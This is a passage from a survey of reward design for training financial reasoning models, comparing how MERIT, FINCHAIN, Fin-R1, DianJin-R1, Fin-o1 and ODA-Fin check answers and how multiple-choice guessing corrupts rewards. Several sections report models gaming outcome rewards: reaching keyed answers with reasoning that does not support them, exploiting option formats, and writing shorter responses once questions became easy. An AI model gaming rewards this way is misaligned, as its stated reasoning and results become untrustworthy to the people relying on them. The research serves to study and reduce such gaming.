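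MoFin had the highest execution accuracy in the competition but came second on program accuracy, with 75.00%. HUET came first on program accuracy with 76.63%, and its execution accuracy was 79.88%. About one in twelve of MoFin's right answers came from a program that didn't match the annotated one. Some of those programs were surely valid, but Nguyen and colleagues also found that the model misused operations. When a question asked for the sum of all but one value in a column, the model often summed the whole column, which gave a wrong answer even though the interpreter added correctly.

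#### Rewarding cells and steps

In MERIT, from October 2026, Jiang and colleagues instead have the model cite the table cells it uses, write out its calculation and state an answer. The reward is

r = answer + 0.5 × evidence + 0.5 × calculation + 0.5 × format

The answer, calculation and format scores are each 0 or 1. The calculation score is 1 if running the model's calculation gives the same number as running the reference calculation. The evidence score is

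2 × matching cells ÷ (cells cited + cells in the reference)

A cell matches only if its row, column and value are all right.

The table applies these rules to the eight invented answers to the growth question, assuming every response cites its cells and follows the format.

| Final answer | Working | Evidence | Calculation | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 ÷ 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | +1.96 |
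| 2% | 20 ÷ 1,020, rounded | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | +1.06 |
| 1.96% | 20 ÷ 1,020 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.73 |
| 102% | 1,020 ÷ 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.73 |
| 20 | stopped after subtracting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.73 |
| 3% | misread 1,020 as 1,030 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −1.18 |
| 0.2% | 20 ÷ 1,000, with a slip | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | +0.17 |
| 0.02% | 20 ÷ 1,000, stray percent sign | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | +0.17 |

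With a reward on the number alone, training on this group favoured dividing by the wrong year. With MERIT's rewards, the advantages sum to +0.34 for the responses that divided by the wrong year and +1.12 for those that divided a change by 1,000, so training now favours the right formula. However, two responses with wrong final answers also become slightly more likely.

The calculation score still compares numbers, but it does so before the model rounds. It catches 20 ÷ 1,020 because 0.0196 differs from 0.02. It would not catch the program that left out the value per share, because that calculation gives exactly the right number. The evidence score might, since the response would cite too few cells, but it would also penalise a response that used the opening and closing balances for the tax question when the reference used the movements.

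The measured benefit of the extra rewards is small. Jiang and colleagues trained four versions from the same starting model, which had already learned through SFT to cite cells and show calculations.

| Training | TAT-QA | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 85.10% | 83.34% |
| then reward for the answer | 87.18% | 85.01% |
| answer and evidence | 87.05% | 85.11% |
| answer and calculation | 88.08% | 85.39% |
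| all rewards | 87.56% | 85.45% |

Reinforcement learning added 2.11 points on average, of which 1.67 came from rewarding the answer alone. The other rewards added 0.44 points, which could be chance. This is decent evidence that, after good supervised fine-tuning, a plain answer reward gets most of the available gain in accuracy. The other rewards could still improve the reasoning, because final-answer accuracy doesn't rise when a model replaces a lucky method with a sound one.

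On FinQA, which was not in the training data, the full system scored 47.60%, slightly below the starting model's 48.55%. The improvement on TAT-QA therefore did not carry over to a very similar financial dataset, even with rewards for evidence and calculation.

### Checking every step with templates

The figures in FinQA's questions are fixed, so a coincidence such as two equal share values never changes. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with 290 templates, each a Python function that draws random figures, inserts them into a question and computes every step of the solution. The templates cover 58 topics, from compound interest to sustainable finance. Xie and colleagues built them to test models, but a developer could also use them to compute rewards.

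In one template, an investor adds money to an account partway through. The investor might, for example, deposit $5,000 at 6% a year, add $1,000 after one year, and ask for the total interest after five years.

| Step | Correct | Deposit grown for five years instead of four |
|---|---|---|
| value of the first $5,000 | $6,691.13 | $6,691.13 |
| value of the extra $1,000 | $1,262.48 | $1,338.23 |
| total interest | $1,953.61 | $2,029.36 |

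Xie and colleagues accept a number within 5% of the reference. The wrong final answer is 3.9% too high, so it passes. The wrong value for the deposit is 6% too high, so a check on that step catches the mistake. With new figures, the error in the final answer would often exceed 5%.

The step score, ChainEval, aligns the model's steps with the reference steps in order. A pair of steps counts only if their results agree, and it counts for more when their wording is more similar. The final answer makes up 10% of the total score.

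Experts rated the reasoning and the final answer in 100 responses, and the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation above 0.94. This supports rewarding the final number, at least for problems that supply all the figures. But the correlation may be inflated because the responses came from five models chosen to differ widely in quality.

The automatic scores differ more. Fin-R1 and Fin-o1, two financial models, both got about 52.8% of the final answers right, but their step scores were 58.1 and 41.5. Some of this difference may come from how the models present their solutions. The scoring program looks for labels such as "Step 1", and responses could have at most 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the final answers right under these rules, compared with 84% for DeepSeek-V3.2, so the rules probably penalised long reasoning. Rewarding such a score could teach a model to imitate the layout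 of the reference solution.

Templates can also be wrong, and one faulty template can produce any number of questions with wrong answer keys. Experts found and corrected mistakes in 29 of the 290. The template in the example has a subtler flaw. It rounds the interest rate per period to four decimals. At 7% a year, compounded monthly, 0.5833% becomes 0.58%, which understates the interest on the first deposit by about 0.7% after seven years. An exact answer would still pass with the 5% tolerance but would fail with Tang and colleagues' limit of 0.2%. A developer who wants strict checks would have to remove the rounding first.

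*Fin-PRM* (2025) trains a model to score the steps of written solutions that don't follow a template. Part of the training signal comes from continuing the reasoning eight times from a given step and counting how many continuations reach the correct answer, so the step scores still depend partly on the final answer. When a financial rule can be written as a formula, a solver can do the checking instead, as in *FormaFin* (2026) for loan agreements.

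## Exam questions with answer options and the problem of guessing

Professional exams offer many more questions with answer keys than the datasets built on company reports. To build the financial model DianJin-R1, Zhu and colleagues drew on CFLUE, which has 38,638 multiple-choice questions from 15 types of Chinese mock exam. CFLUE is nearly five times the size of FinQA, and most of the questions they selected include a detailed explanation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *FinWorld*, collected over 80,000 samples for training models in financial reasoning, from sources that include FinQA and material for the CFA and ACCA, an accounting qualification. Answers are also easy to check, because a program only has to compare option letters and doesn't have to deal with units, scale, signs or rounding. For DianJin-R1, matching option letters was the only accuracy reward.

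A correct letter is weaker evidence of reasoning than a correct number, though. Suppose the growth question came with the options 2%, 50%, 300% and −80%. A model that detects that revenue rose slightly can pick 2% without calculating anything. A model that divides by the wrong year's revenue gets 1.96% and picks 2% as the nearest option. The options work like a very wide tolerance. They also reveal mistakes in a way that a question asking for a number does not, because a model that arrives at 102% can find that no option matches and try again.

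### How often a guess earns the reward

If a model guesses blindly among four options, each response has a 25% chance of being right. All eight responses in a group are wrong with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so about 90% of groups contain at least one right answer. Almost none of these groups are entirely right, so nearly all of them change the model. On average, two of the eight guesses match the key. In a group with exactly two matches, each match gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the two matching answers to the growth question. If the question asked for a number and the model couldn't solve it, all eight responses would usually score zero and the model wouldn't be updated.

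Guessing also undermines the practice of discarding unanimous groups, because random guesses produce mixed groups even on questions far beyond the model's ability.

Now suppose that the model reasons validly with probability v and then always picks the right option, and that it otherwise guesses among n options. The share of rewards that go to responses without valid reasoning is

((1 − v) ÷ n) ÷ (v + (1 − v) ÷ n)

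If a model reaches the right answer by valid reasoning on 20% of four-option questions (v = 20%) and guesses at random on the rest, it guesses right on another 80% × 25% = 20%. Half of its rewards are then false positives, given for right answers reached without valid reasoning.

| Answer format | Chance that a guess is right | Mixed groups of eight if the model only guesses | Rewards without valid reasoning, at v = 20% |
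|---|---|---|---|
| two options | 50% | 99% | 67% |
| three options, as in the CFA exams | 33% | 96% | 57% |
| four options | 25% | 90% | 50% |
| ten options | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| four options, any number of them right | 7% | 42% | 21% |
| free number | 1% (assumed) | 8% | 4% |

The row for several right options assumes that the model guesses among all 15 possible sets and must name exactly the right one. The 1% for free numbers is only an illustration, and it would be too low for growth questions whose answer keys are whole percentages.

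Question difficulty matters even more than format. With four options, 14% of rewards go to answers without valid reasoning if the model reasons validly 60% of the time, and 83% do if it reasons validly 5% of the time. Developers who select hard questions therefore get more lucky rewards, as well as more wrong answer keys.

### Weak and strong wrong options

Models seldom guess blindly. They can often rule out an option because it has the wrong order of magnitude or sounds too absolute, even when they don't know the answer. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, include both habits in one formula for the chance that invalid reasoning ends at the right option:

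(1 − λ) × s + λ ÷ n

Here λ is the weight of random guessing, n is the number of options, and s is the probability that the model's preferences lead it to the right option despite flawed reasoning. When the model can easily eliminate the wrong options, s is large.

With invented values of 0.5 for λ and 0.6 for s, invalid reasoning succeeds 42.5% of the time when there are four options. Increasing the number of options to ten without changing s lowers this only to 35%. Keeping four options but replacing the wrong ones with tempting alternatives, so that s falls to 0.1, lowers it to 17.5%. For the growth question, tempting alternatives would be 1.96%, 102% and 0.02%, each of which matches a common mistake.

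To test the effect of the number of options, Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general academic knowledge, and randomly removed wrong options to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They trained two small models on each version with GRPO and tested them on all five versions, including the original. The table shows part of the results.

| Options in training | Llama-3.1-8B, two-option test | Llama, ten-option test | Llama, average of five tests | Qwen2-7B, two-option test | Qwen, ten-option test | Qwen, average of five tests |
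|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27% | 52.44% | 63.06% | 77.61% | 46.66% | 58.86% |
| 4 | 79.95% | 56.19% | 65.46% | 72.15% | 48.57% | 59.20% |
| 10 | 76.98% | 58.61% | 65.78% | 68.68% | 50.07% | 58.75% |

Going from four options to ten made little difference on average, although it cuts the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 10%. The models mostly did best when the test had about as many options as the training questions. After training on two options, a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, gained 4.3 points on two-option tests but only 0.3 points on ten-option tests. The two smaller models also began to choose A and B disproportionately often among ten options after such training. Much of what the models learned was evidently how to handle a particular format. If a model trained on CFA questions, which have three options, improves on other three-option questions, part of that gain probably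 comes from learning the format.

The quality of the wrong options mattered more. Guo and colleagues had a model attempt each question eight times and recorded how often it chose each wrong option. They then trained models on two-option questions that paired the correct answer with either the most-chosen or the least-chosen wrong option. Qwen2-7B scored 46.98% on the ten-option test after training with the most-chosen options and 39.87% with the least-chosen ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.22% and 49.36%. With the least-chosen options, the models soon answered many questions correctly on every attempt and wrote shorter responses, which suggests that they had stopped working the questions out. Even with a 50% chance of guessing right, training with the most-chosen options was about as effective as training with randomly selected ones, or slightly better.

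To address this, a model writes new wrong options, keeps those that attract wrong answers and replaces the weakest over seven rounds. Guo and colleagues applied this method to about 10,000 four-option medical exam questions from the MedQA collection and compared it with several ways of removing the options. The scores are averages over five medical tests.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
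| none | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| original options | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| options removed | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| rewritten as open questions by a model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| improved wrong options | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The paper's headline gain of about 3.2 points is relative to the untrained models. Compared with training on the original options, the gain is 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. A repeat with three random seeds gave nearly the same scores for the improved options. However, its scores for the original options are within 0.1 points of the untrained models' scores in the main results, so the repeat may have used the wrong baseline. On law questions, which are closer to financial regulation, the improved options raised a larger model's score from 68.3% to 71.1% over three runs. The test set had only about 100 questions,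 so the gain is about three more right answers per run.

The direct evidence on lucky rewards is stronger. A model judged sampled responses, and people verified its judgments. The share of responses with a right answer but flawed reasoning fell from 24.1% to 9.5% when the number of options rose from two to ten, and from 26.0% to 11.0% with the improved wrong options. The seven rounds took about an hour and a half on eight GPUs, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training.

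An option generated to be wrong can be correct. In 222 of 5,000 questions, the generator at least once produced an option equivalent to the correct answer, such as "thiamine" when the answer was "vitamin B1". A separate check caught these. In finance, a generator might similarly produce "net assets" when the answer is "total equity", and without a check, a correct choice would be marked wrong.

### Right answers that the reasoning doesn't support

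Experiments in medicine, visual problem solving and puzzles show that rewarding right answers often doesn't improve the reasoning, which makes guessing a more serious problem.

Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) used only multiple-choice questions in the reinforcement learning stage of *Gazal-R1*, a 32-billion-parameter medical model. They report that the model could reach the correct letter through completely illogical or factually wrong reasoning, but they did not measure how often this happened. The stage had a small benefit, raising scores on three medical tests by 0.2 to 2.3 points and lowering the score on a fourth by 0.4 points.

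Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, measured the problem on mathematical and general questions about images. In one example, the model's reasoning arrived at −11 but its final answer was 10, which matched the key. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for the final answer, and its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. When they counted only right answers that the reasoning supported, accuracy rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Right answers that the reasoning didn't support therefore rose from 1.7% to 6.2% of all responses. They used a model to judge whether reasoning and answer agreed, so the exact figures are uncertain. Supported accuracy was about 51% early in training before it declined, so stopping sooner would have preserved some of the improvement.

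Answer options can't be the whole explanation, because similar results appear in puzzles and algorithmic tasks. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 such tasks. They tested whether a model used its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at different points and measuring how much the probability of the final answer changed. They tested whether the reasoning was complete by removing the answer from it and checking whether another model gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the question and reasoning together.

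For one model with 3 billion parameters, the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training and the second fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended low, a version trained to answer without any reasoning did at least as well. The model may have worked out the answers without writing the steps down, so they weren't necessarily lucky. But a reader could not use the written reasoning to check them, which would be a serious defect in a financial report.

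The results were better on some mathematical tasks, such as geometry, where training made the model write out concrete calculations that led to the answer. A long financial calculation probably encourages this too, because few small models can do it in one step. Choosing a letter doesn't require the same written work, so numeric questions seem better when the answer can be calculated.

### Removing the options

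Developers can prevent guessing among options by removing them. In *FEVO*, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) did this for a financial model by having DeepSeek-R1 turn exam questions into open ones. They then filtered out questions that were unclear, incomplete, unsolvable or hard to check, which left about 32,000 for reinforcement learning. Some came from individual options of the same original question, which increased the amount of data. This method risks turning an option into a question such as "Is this statement correct?", which has only two answers and is easier to guess than the original.

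Training on the open questions raised the model's CFLUE score from 78.1% to 85.2%, so a model trained without answer options can still improve on multiple-choice tests. But Pang and colleagues compared training stages, not question formats, so the result doesn't show whether removing the options helped.

Guo and colleagues compared training on medical questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised Llama's average score by 1.0 to 1.5 points over training on the original options, depending on the method, but Qwen's stayed the same or fell slightly. On average, both models did better with improved wrong options than with no options. On PubMedQA, however, where the answer is yes, no or maybe instead of an option letter, Llama did slightly better after training without options. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the closer match between training and test formats.

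Many questions can't be converted to open versions. "Which of the following is not a duty of the auditor?" has many right answers without its options, and the answer to "Which statement best describes the risk?" depends on the options offered. Open answers are also harder to check. In DianJin-R1's data, answers to open versions of CFLUE questions averaged 486 tokens, compared with 96 for the multiple-choice versions. Zhu and colleagues used the open versions only for SFT. Pang and colleagues used a model to judge long answers that the written rules had rejected, which adds expense and errors.

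Calculation questions are easy to handle. If the options are four dollar amounts, a developer can delete them and use the correct amount as the key for a rule-based checker. CFA questions often ask which option is "closest to" the answer, so the stored amount may be rounded, and the developer should recompute it before setting a tolerance.

Some researchers instead turn open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) has the model pick the better of two responses to a task, so that a simple rule can check its choice. This makes tasks without a numeric answer usable, but a random choice earns the reward half the time.

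### Requiring every right option

Some exam questions have several right options, and a checker can reward only the complete set. With four options, this lowers the chance that a blind guess is correct from 1 in 4 to 1 in 15. Much of the advantage disappears if the question specifies how many options are right. "Choose two" leaves six possible pairs. In the example with v = 20%, 40% of rewards would then go to responses without valid reasoning, compared with 21% when the number is unknown.

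Partial credit would also undo the remedy. If the checker scored each option separately, a model that flipped a coin for each of the four would earn half the credit on average. Elimination still helps too, because a model that can judge two options correctly has at most four possible answers left. Guo and colleagues only tested questions with a single right option, so the case for this remedy rests on the arithmetic. The remedy takes almost no extra work where such questions exist, but turning ordinary questions into this format would require someone to write and check new options.

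### Scoring the reasoning

A developer can keep the answer letters and add a reward for the reasoning. Jia and colleagues tried three versions of this with the same data and starting model. Scoring each reasoning step with a trained model did not help, and supported accuracy ended at 46.8%. Having a language model grade each response separately raised it to 52.3%. Having the language model rank all the correct responses to a question worked best, with supported accuracy of 54.7% and overall accuracy of 55.9%.

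Ranking eight responses also takes only one call to the judge, while grading them separately takes eight. When the researchers repeated the scoring four times on the same responses, the rewards from ranking varied 38% less than those from separate grading. But even one judge call per question takes far more compute than comparing two letters, and a model can still learn to exploit the judge.

There are easier ways to make the reasoning matter. For eight of the puzzles where the reasoning had become almost useless, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's explanations before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, the score for complete reasoning after reinforcement learning was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without them. Rewarding their two measures directly also improved the reasoning and left accuracy about the same. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable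 Composite Rewards* (2025) penalised medical question-answering responses that gave no reasoning or put the answer in the wrong place. Small models trained with these penalties broke the rules less often and kept good accuracy. But requiring some reasoning doesn't ensure that it is valid.

### Dropping questions that the options give away

A model can sometimes pick the right option without reading the question, perhaps because it is the longest or the only one with a plausible value. A developer can test for this by showing the model only the options several times and dropping the question if the model picks the right one much more often than chance. The developer has to shuffle the options between attempts, because otherwise a model that always picks B would get every question with the key B right.

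This check should take minutes, since the letter-only evaluations by Guo and colleagues took less than five minutes per round for about 10,000 questions. They did not test it as a remedy, so its effect on training is unknown. It would also remove some good questions. For example, a model that knows the law can answer "Which statement about insider trading is correct?" from the options alone. The check is therefore safer for calculations and case studies than for questions about rules.

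### What exam questions add

Questions about rules are also the best reason to keep exam data. Professional exams cover regulation, ethics, accounting standards and the meaning of financial concepts, which FinQA and TAT-QA mostly leave out. An analyst needs this knowledge to choose a suitable measure or to recognise that a transaction isn't allowed. But unless an exam deliberately omits information, one of the options gives the correct conclusion, so the model only has to recognise it.

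Lucky rewards also do less damage than one might expect from their number, because some of their effects cancel out. With four options, valid reasoning in the earlier example always earns 1 and a blind guess earns 0.25 on average. The formula for checker errors then has α = 0.25 and β = 0, so 75% of the difference between right and wrong reasoning remains. If every response in a group is a blind guess, the rewards carry no information about the reasoning. This resembles an experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), where a coin flip decided each response's reward. Bad reasoning that is rewarded by luck on one pass will probably go unrewarded on another, so the updates for and against it roughly cancel over many passes.

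Two effects don't cancel out over repeated training passes. Successfully eliminating wrong options earns more reward than blind guessing on every pass, so training strengthens that habit. The correct letter for a given question also stays the same, so the model can learn to choose it without improving its reasoning. This may still teach a useful fact if the question is about a legal limit, but with a calculation the model learns only the answer to that one exercise.

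*Med-RLVR* (2025) trained a small model on medical multiple-choice questions without any worked solutions. The model did about as well as one trained with SFT on questions like those in training and about 8 points better on unfamiliar ones. That gain suggests the model learned more than how to guess or memorise letters, though practice with the format may account for some of it. In finance, it therefore makes sense to turn exam calculations into numeric questions and to keep the answer options, with more plausible wrong ones, for questions about rules and concepts.

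## How Fin-R1, DianJin-R1 and later financial models were trained

Most developers of financial reasoning models fine-tune a small open-weight model, usually from Alibaba's Qwen series, on worked solutions from a stronger model, and then use GRPO to reward correct answers. They differ mainly in which questions they use for the rewards and how they check the answers. A model can be fine-tuned on FinQA without ever being rewarded for a numeric answer.

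### Fin-R1: a broad mix and a model judge

Liu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. They collected 60,091 training examples in Chinese and English from ten sources.

| Source | Examples | Share | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCorpus | 29,288 | 48.7% | Chinese financial knowledge |
| Finance-Instruct-500K | 11,300 | 18.8% | financial terms and expertise |
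| ConvFinQA | 7,629 | 12.7% | conversations about company reports |
| FinQA | 2,948 | 4.9% | calculations from company reports |
| FinanceIQ | 2,596 | 4.3% | Chinese exam questions |
| TFNS | 2,451 | 4.1% | sentiment of tweets about finance |
| FinCUGE | 2,000 | 3.3% | mixed tasks, such as finding causes of events |
| Ant-Finance | 1,548 | 2.6% | simpler business and compliance questions |
| FinPEE and FinanceQT | 331 | 0.6% | entrance exam calculations and trading code |

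FinQA and ConvFinQA together supply 10,577 examples, or about 18%. Most of Fin-R1's fine-tuning therefore had nothing to do with calculating from company reports.

DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning and answer for every question. Liu and colleagues kept a response to an objective question only if its answer matched the key, and they used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge answers to open-ended questions. The same model then scored the reasoning on seven criteria, including logical consistency, relevance to the task, lack of repetition and overlap with the terms in the standard answer. A response had to meet all seven. One criterion required at least three steps, so a short but valid solution to a one-step FinQA question could fail. Liu and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings on only 20 examples.

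The reward stage used only objective questions, including those that filtering had removed from fine-tuning because DeepSeek-R1 answered them incorrectly. These questions covered classification as well as arithmetic. In the paper's example, the model has to label a tweet about US consumers who fear for their jobs as 0 for bearish, 1 for bullish or 2 for neutral, and the correct answer is 0. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the questions in this stage required a calculation.

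The reward is the sum of two scores, each 0 or 1:

reward = format + accuracy

A response earns the format point if its reasoning and answer are inside their own tags, with nothing outside them. It earns the accuracy point if Qwen2.5-Max, a larger model, judges that the tagged answer means the same as the answer key. Only the format check is rule-based, though Liu and colleagues use the term "rule-based" for both rewards. Because the two rewards have equal weight, a right answer followed by text outside the tags earns 1 point, the same as a wrong answer in perfect format.

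Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model before applying GRPO because GRPO alone often produced incoherent text. In one example, the model's answer to a question about a price-earnings ratio included the words "apple banana". They attribute the incoherence to a reward based only on the final answer, not the reasoning. During GRPO, they also penalised drift from the fine-tuned model, partly to preserve the knowledge gained in fine-tuning.

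### DianJin-R1: rewards for exam letters only

Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud trained DianJin-R1 from the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They removed CFLUE exam questions that had fewer than 15 tokens, that all of their small test models answered correctly, or that GPT-4o flagged as ambiguous. They dropped the easy questions on the grounds that these may do little to improve reasoning. They filtered FinQA by length and difficulty too, but not by ambiguity, even though many of its questions are unclear.

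DeepSeek-R1 then had up to three attempts at each exam question. GPT-4o checked whether the answer matched the key and whether the reasoning agreed with the explanation supplied with the question. Responses that passed both checks became fine-tuning examples. GPT-4o also rewrote exam questions as open-ended questions. These and the FinQA questions went through the same process.

The third source was a private collection of customer-service dialogues. For each one, the model has to decide whether the agent broke a compliance rule. Zhu and colleagues turned the guidelines people usually use for this into a flowchart of conditions. They gave each condition to a separate copy of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and had GPT-4o merge the results into one piece of reasoning. Running the copies takes about eight model calls per dialogue, so the team used them only to write training examples for a model that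 needs a single call.

DianJin-R1's fine-tuning set had 38,368 examples: 26,672 multiple-choice exam questions, 5,045 open-ended exam questions, 4,851 FinQA questions and 1,800 dialogues. The reward stage used only 4,096 Chinese multiple-choice questions, with one point for format and one for an exact match with the correct option. The model therefore learned to calculate from company reports, as FinQA requires, entirely by imitation, and its rewards provide no direct evidence about numeric answer keys.

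The paper is inconsistent about where the 4,096 questions came from. According to the main text, they came from the hard set, which contains questions that DeepSeek-R1 failed to answer correctly with consistent reasoning in three attempts. A footnote gives the source as the set DeepSeek-R1 had solved, in which case the paper's model would already have been trained on worked solutions to the same questions. The main text is probably right, because another footnote lists the hard sets from the other sources as future additions to the reward stage. Some questions in the hard set may not be difficult, though, since DeepSeek-R1 may have picked the right option and failed only because its reasoning differed from the explanation.

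The model gave eight responses per question on each of five passes, or about 164,000 in total. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why they started with multiple-choice questions, but option letters are the easiest answers to check.

### Fin-o1: points for logic and long documents

*Fin-o1* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objected that the data for Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 mostly taught financial knowledge, and that FinQA was the only source of reasoning tasks. The criticism is broadly fair, though it overlooks ConvFinQA, the third-largest source in Fin-R1's data. Qian, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on 9,186 examples from seven datasets: FinQA, ConvFinQA, TAT-QA, DocFinQA, DocMath-Eval, BizBench and EconLogicQA, which tests reasoning about economic events.

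The seven datasets are less varied than their number suggests, because four draw partly or wholly on FinQA or TAT-QA. Still, Fin-o1's reward stage is much closer to numeric training on company reports than DianJin-R1's.

GPT-4o wrote the worked solutions, with help from annotated programs or sub-questions where a dataset supplied them. For ConvFinQA, it first merged the questions of a conversation into one. GPT-4o also checked each solution and revised the reasoning when it found a mistake. Qian and colleagues preferred this to discarding failed attempts because a small early mistake can invalidate a financial calculation. They then dropped every question that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could answer and split the rest into 7,686 examples for fine-tuning and 1,500 for training with rewards.

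The reward has four parts, each with a score of 0 or 1 before weighting:

reward = answer + logic + 0.1 × format + length × answer

GPT-4o scores the answer and the logic. Rules determine the format and length scores. The length score is 1 if the question comes with more than 8,192 tokens of text. Qian and colleagues added the logic score to discourage shortcuts and the length score to encourage reasoning over long documents.

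The length bonus probably doesn't work as intended. All responses to a question share the same document, so the bonus only doubles the value of a right answer within that group. GRPO then divides by the group's spread, so the larger rewards don't give long documents more weight overall. The bonus does change how much a right answer counts relative to the logic, as an invented group of four well-formatted responses shows.

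| Answer | Reasoning | Reward, short document | Advantage | Reward, long document | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | sound | 2.1 | +1.41 | 3.1 | +1.34 |
| right | faulty | 1.1 | 0 | 2.1 | +0.45 |
| wrong | sound | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | −0.45 |
| wrong | faulty | 0.1 | −1.41 | 0.1 | −1.34 |

When the document is short, the logic score stops a lucky answer from getting a higher reward than sound reasoning with a slip at the end, but with a long document the lucky answer becomes more likely again. This calculation assumes the standard form of GRPO. Qian and colleagues describe the method as a generalised PPO and don't mention comparison within groups, so their software may differ.

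Another weakness is that GPT-4o wrote the solutions, checked them and judged the responses during training. If it gets a financial convention wrong, the error could pass every check.

Qian and colleagues also trained versions with PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO). The PPO version's reward was GPT-4o's judgment of the answer alone, so this version differs from the GRPO version in reward as well as algorithm. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For the worse response, they used GPT-4o's last failed attempt before it found the right answer, because a nearly correct solution is more instructive than an obviously bad one.

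### Agentar-Fin-R1: more weight on weak tasks

Zheng, Du and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, focused mainly on fine-tuning in *Agentar-Fin-R1*. They started from Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. They labelled tasks by setting, such as banking or insurance, and by type, such as recognising what a customer wants. Language models then used a collection of financial documents to generate questions, reasoning and answers for each label, and rewrote existing questions to make them harder.

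These examples had no human-written answer key, so Zheng and colleagues compared the answers of several models, had another model check the reasoning, and had financial experts review a sample. They then trained a rating model on the results and used it to filter the rest. The fine-tuning set combined the filtered examples with their earlier Agentar-DeepFinance-100K dataset and general reasoning data, for a total of about 300,000 examples.

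Zheng and colleagues argue that equal treatment of all examples makes a model overfit to easy, common tasks. They therefore weighted each type of task by

α × (1 − own) + β × max(0, others − own) + γ

where "own" is the share of sampled questions that the model gets right at least once in k attempts, "others" is the average share for several reference models, and α, β and γ are constants. Suppose that α and β are 1 and γ is 0.1. A task on which the model scores 40% and the others 70% gets a weight of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0. A task on which all of them score 90% gets 0.2, so its examples count a fifth as much before the weights are smoothed and rescaled.

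The next stage used GRPO on difficult tasks and more fine-tuning where GRPO failed to improve the model. Zheng and colleagues mention "intricate reward structures" but give no formula and don't say how they judged whether an answer was right. Agentar-Fin-R1 therefore provides useful evidence about financial data and weighting, but little about rewards from numeric answer keys.

After training, they measured accuracy for each label and allocated more data to the weak ones. The target for each task was the best existing result plus a fixed margin, such as 5 or 10 points. This finds gaps efficiently, but it skews the data towards skills that tests can score.

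### ODA-Fin: hard questions with short answers

In *Unlocking Data Value in Finance*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2026) built ODA-Fin from Qwen3-8B using only public data. They gathered 697,034 examples from more than 25 collections, removed near-duplicates, and had Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking write reasoning for examples that lacked it. CompassVerifier-7B, a small model trained to check answers, judged the short answers, and a much larger Qwen model judged the long ones. About 318,000 examples remained for fine-tuning.

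Unlike the developers of Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, Cao and colleagues removed questions that the stronger model got wrong and did not reuse them in the reward stage. They thought these questions were too hard for a small model and likely to add noise. To select difficult questions for that stage, they had the model they were training, once fine-tuned, answer every question in the fine-tuning set four times, and kept those it got wrong more than half the time.

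The stored answer also had to be shorter than 16 tokens, because CompassVerifier-7B had to judge every response during training and is less reliable with long answers. This limit left about 12,000 questions from 22 sources, compared with about 6,000 from 19 sources at a limit of one token and about 25,000 from 24 sources at 128 tokens. It also allowed more calculation questions than the one-token limit would have, since a number such as 9.98% usually takes several tokens.

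The reward multiplies two scores:

reward = format × outcome

The format score adds 0.25 for an opening reasoning tag, 0.25 for a closing tag and 0.5 for exactly one correctly ordered pair. The outcome score is 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for a wrong or unreadable one. A well-formatted wrong answer therefore receives 0.5, more than a right answer without reasoning tags, which receives 0.

Cao and colleagues gave wrong answers partial credit so that the model would get a signal early in training, when right answers are rare. This helps only while some responses have the required tags and others don't. Once every response has them, right answers get 1 and wrong ones get 0.5, which GRPO turns into the same advantages as 1 and 0. A group with only wrong answers then provides no signal, with or without the partial credit.

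Such groups are probably common in this recipe because the model gave only four responses to each question. If each response has a 25% chance of being correct, about 32% of groups of four are all correct or all wrong, compared with 10% of groups of eight.

### Choosing questions that a program can check

In September 2026, Hayrapetyan and colleagues treated question selection as a separate task. They trained three small classifiers to decide whether a question is about finance, whether it lacks necessary context, and whether a simple program could check its answer. They argue that a single quality score would hide these differences. For example, a question about monetary policy may be excellent for fine-tuning but unsuitable for a rule-based reward.

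The last classifier accepts numerical calculations, multiple-choice questions and other questions whose answers a small parser can check. On the validation set, 98% of the questions it accepted were checkable (precision), and it found 92% of the checkable ones (recall), which gives an F1 score of 0.95.

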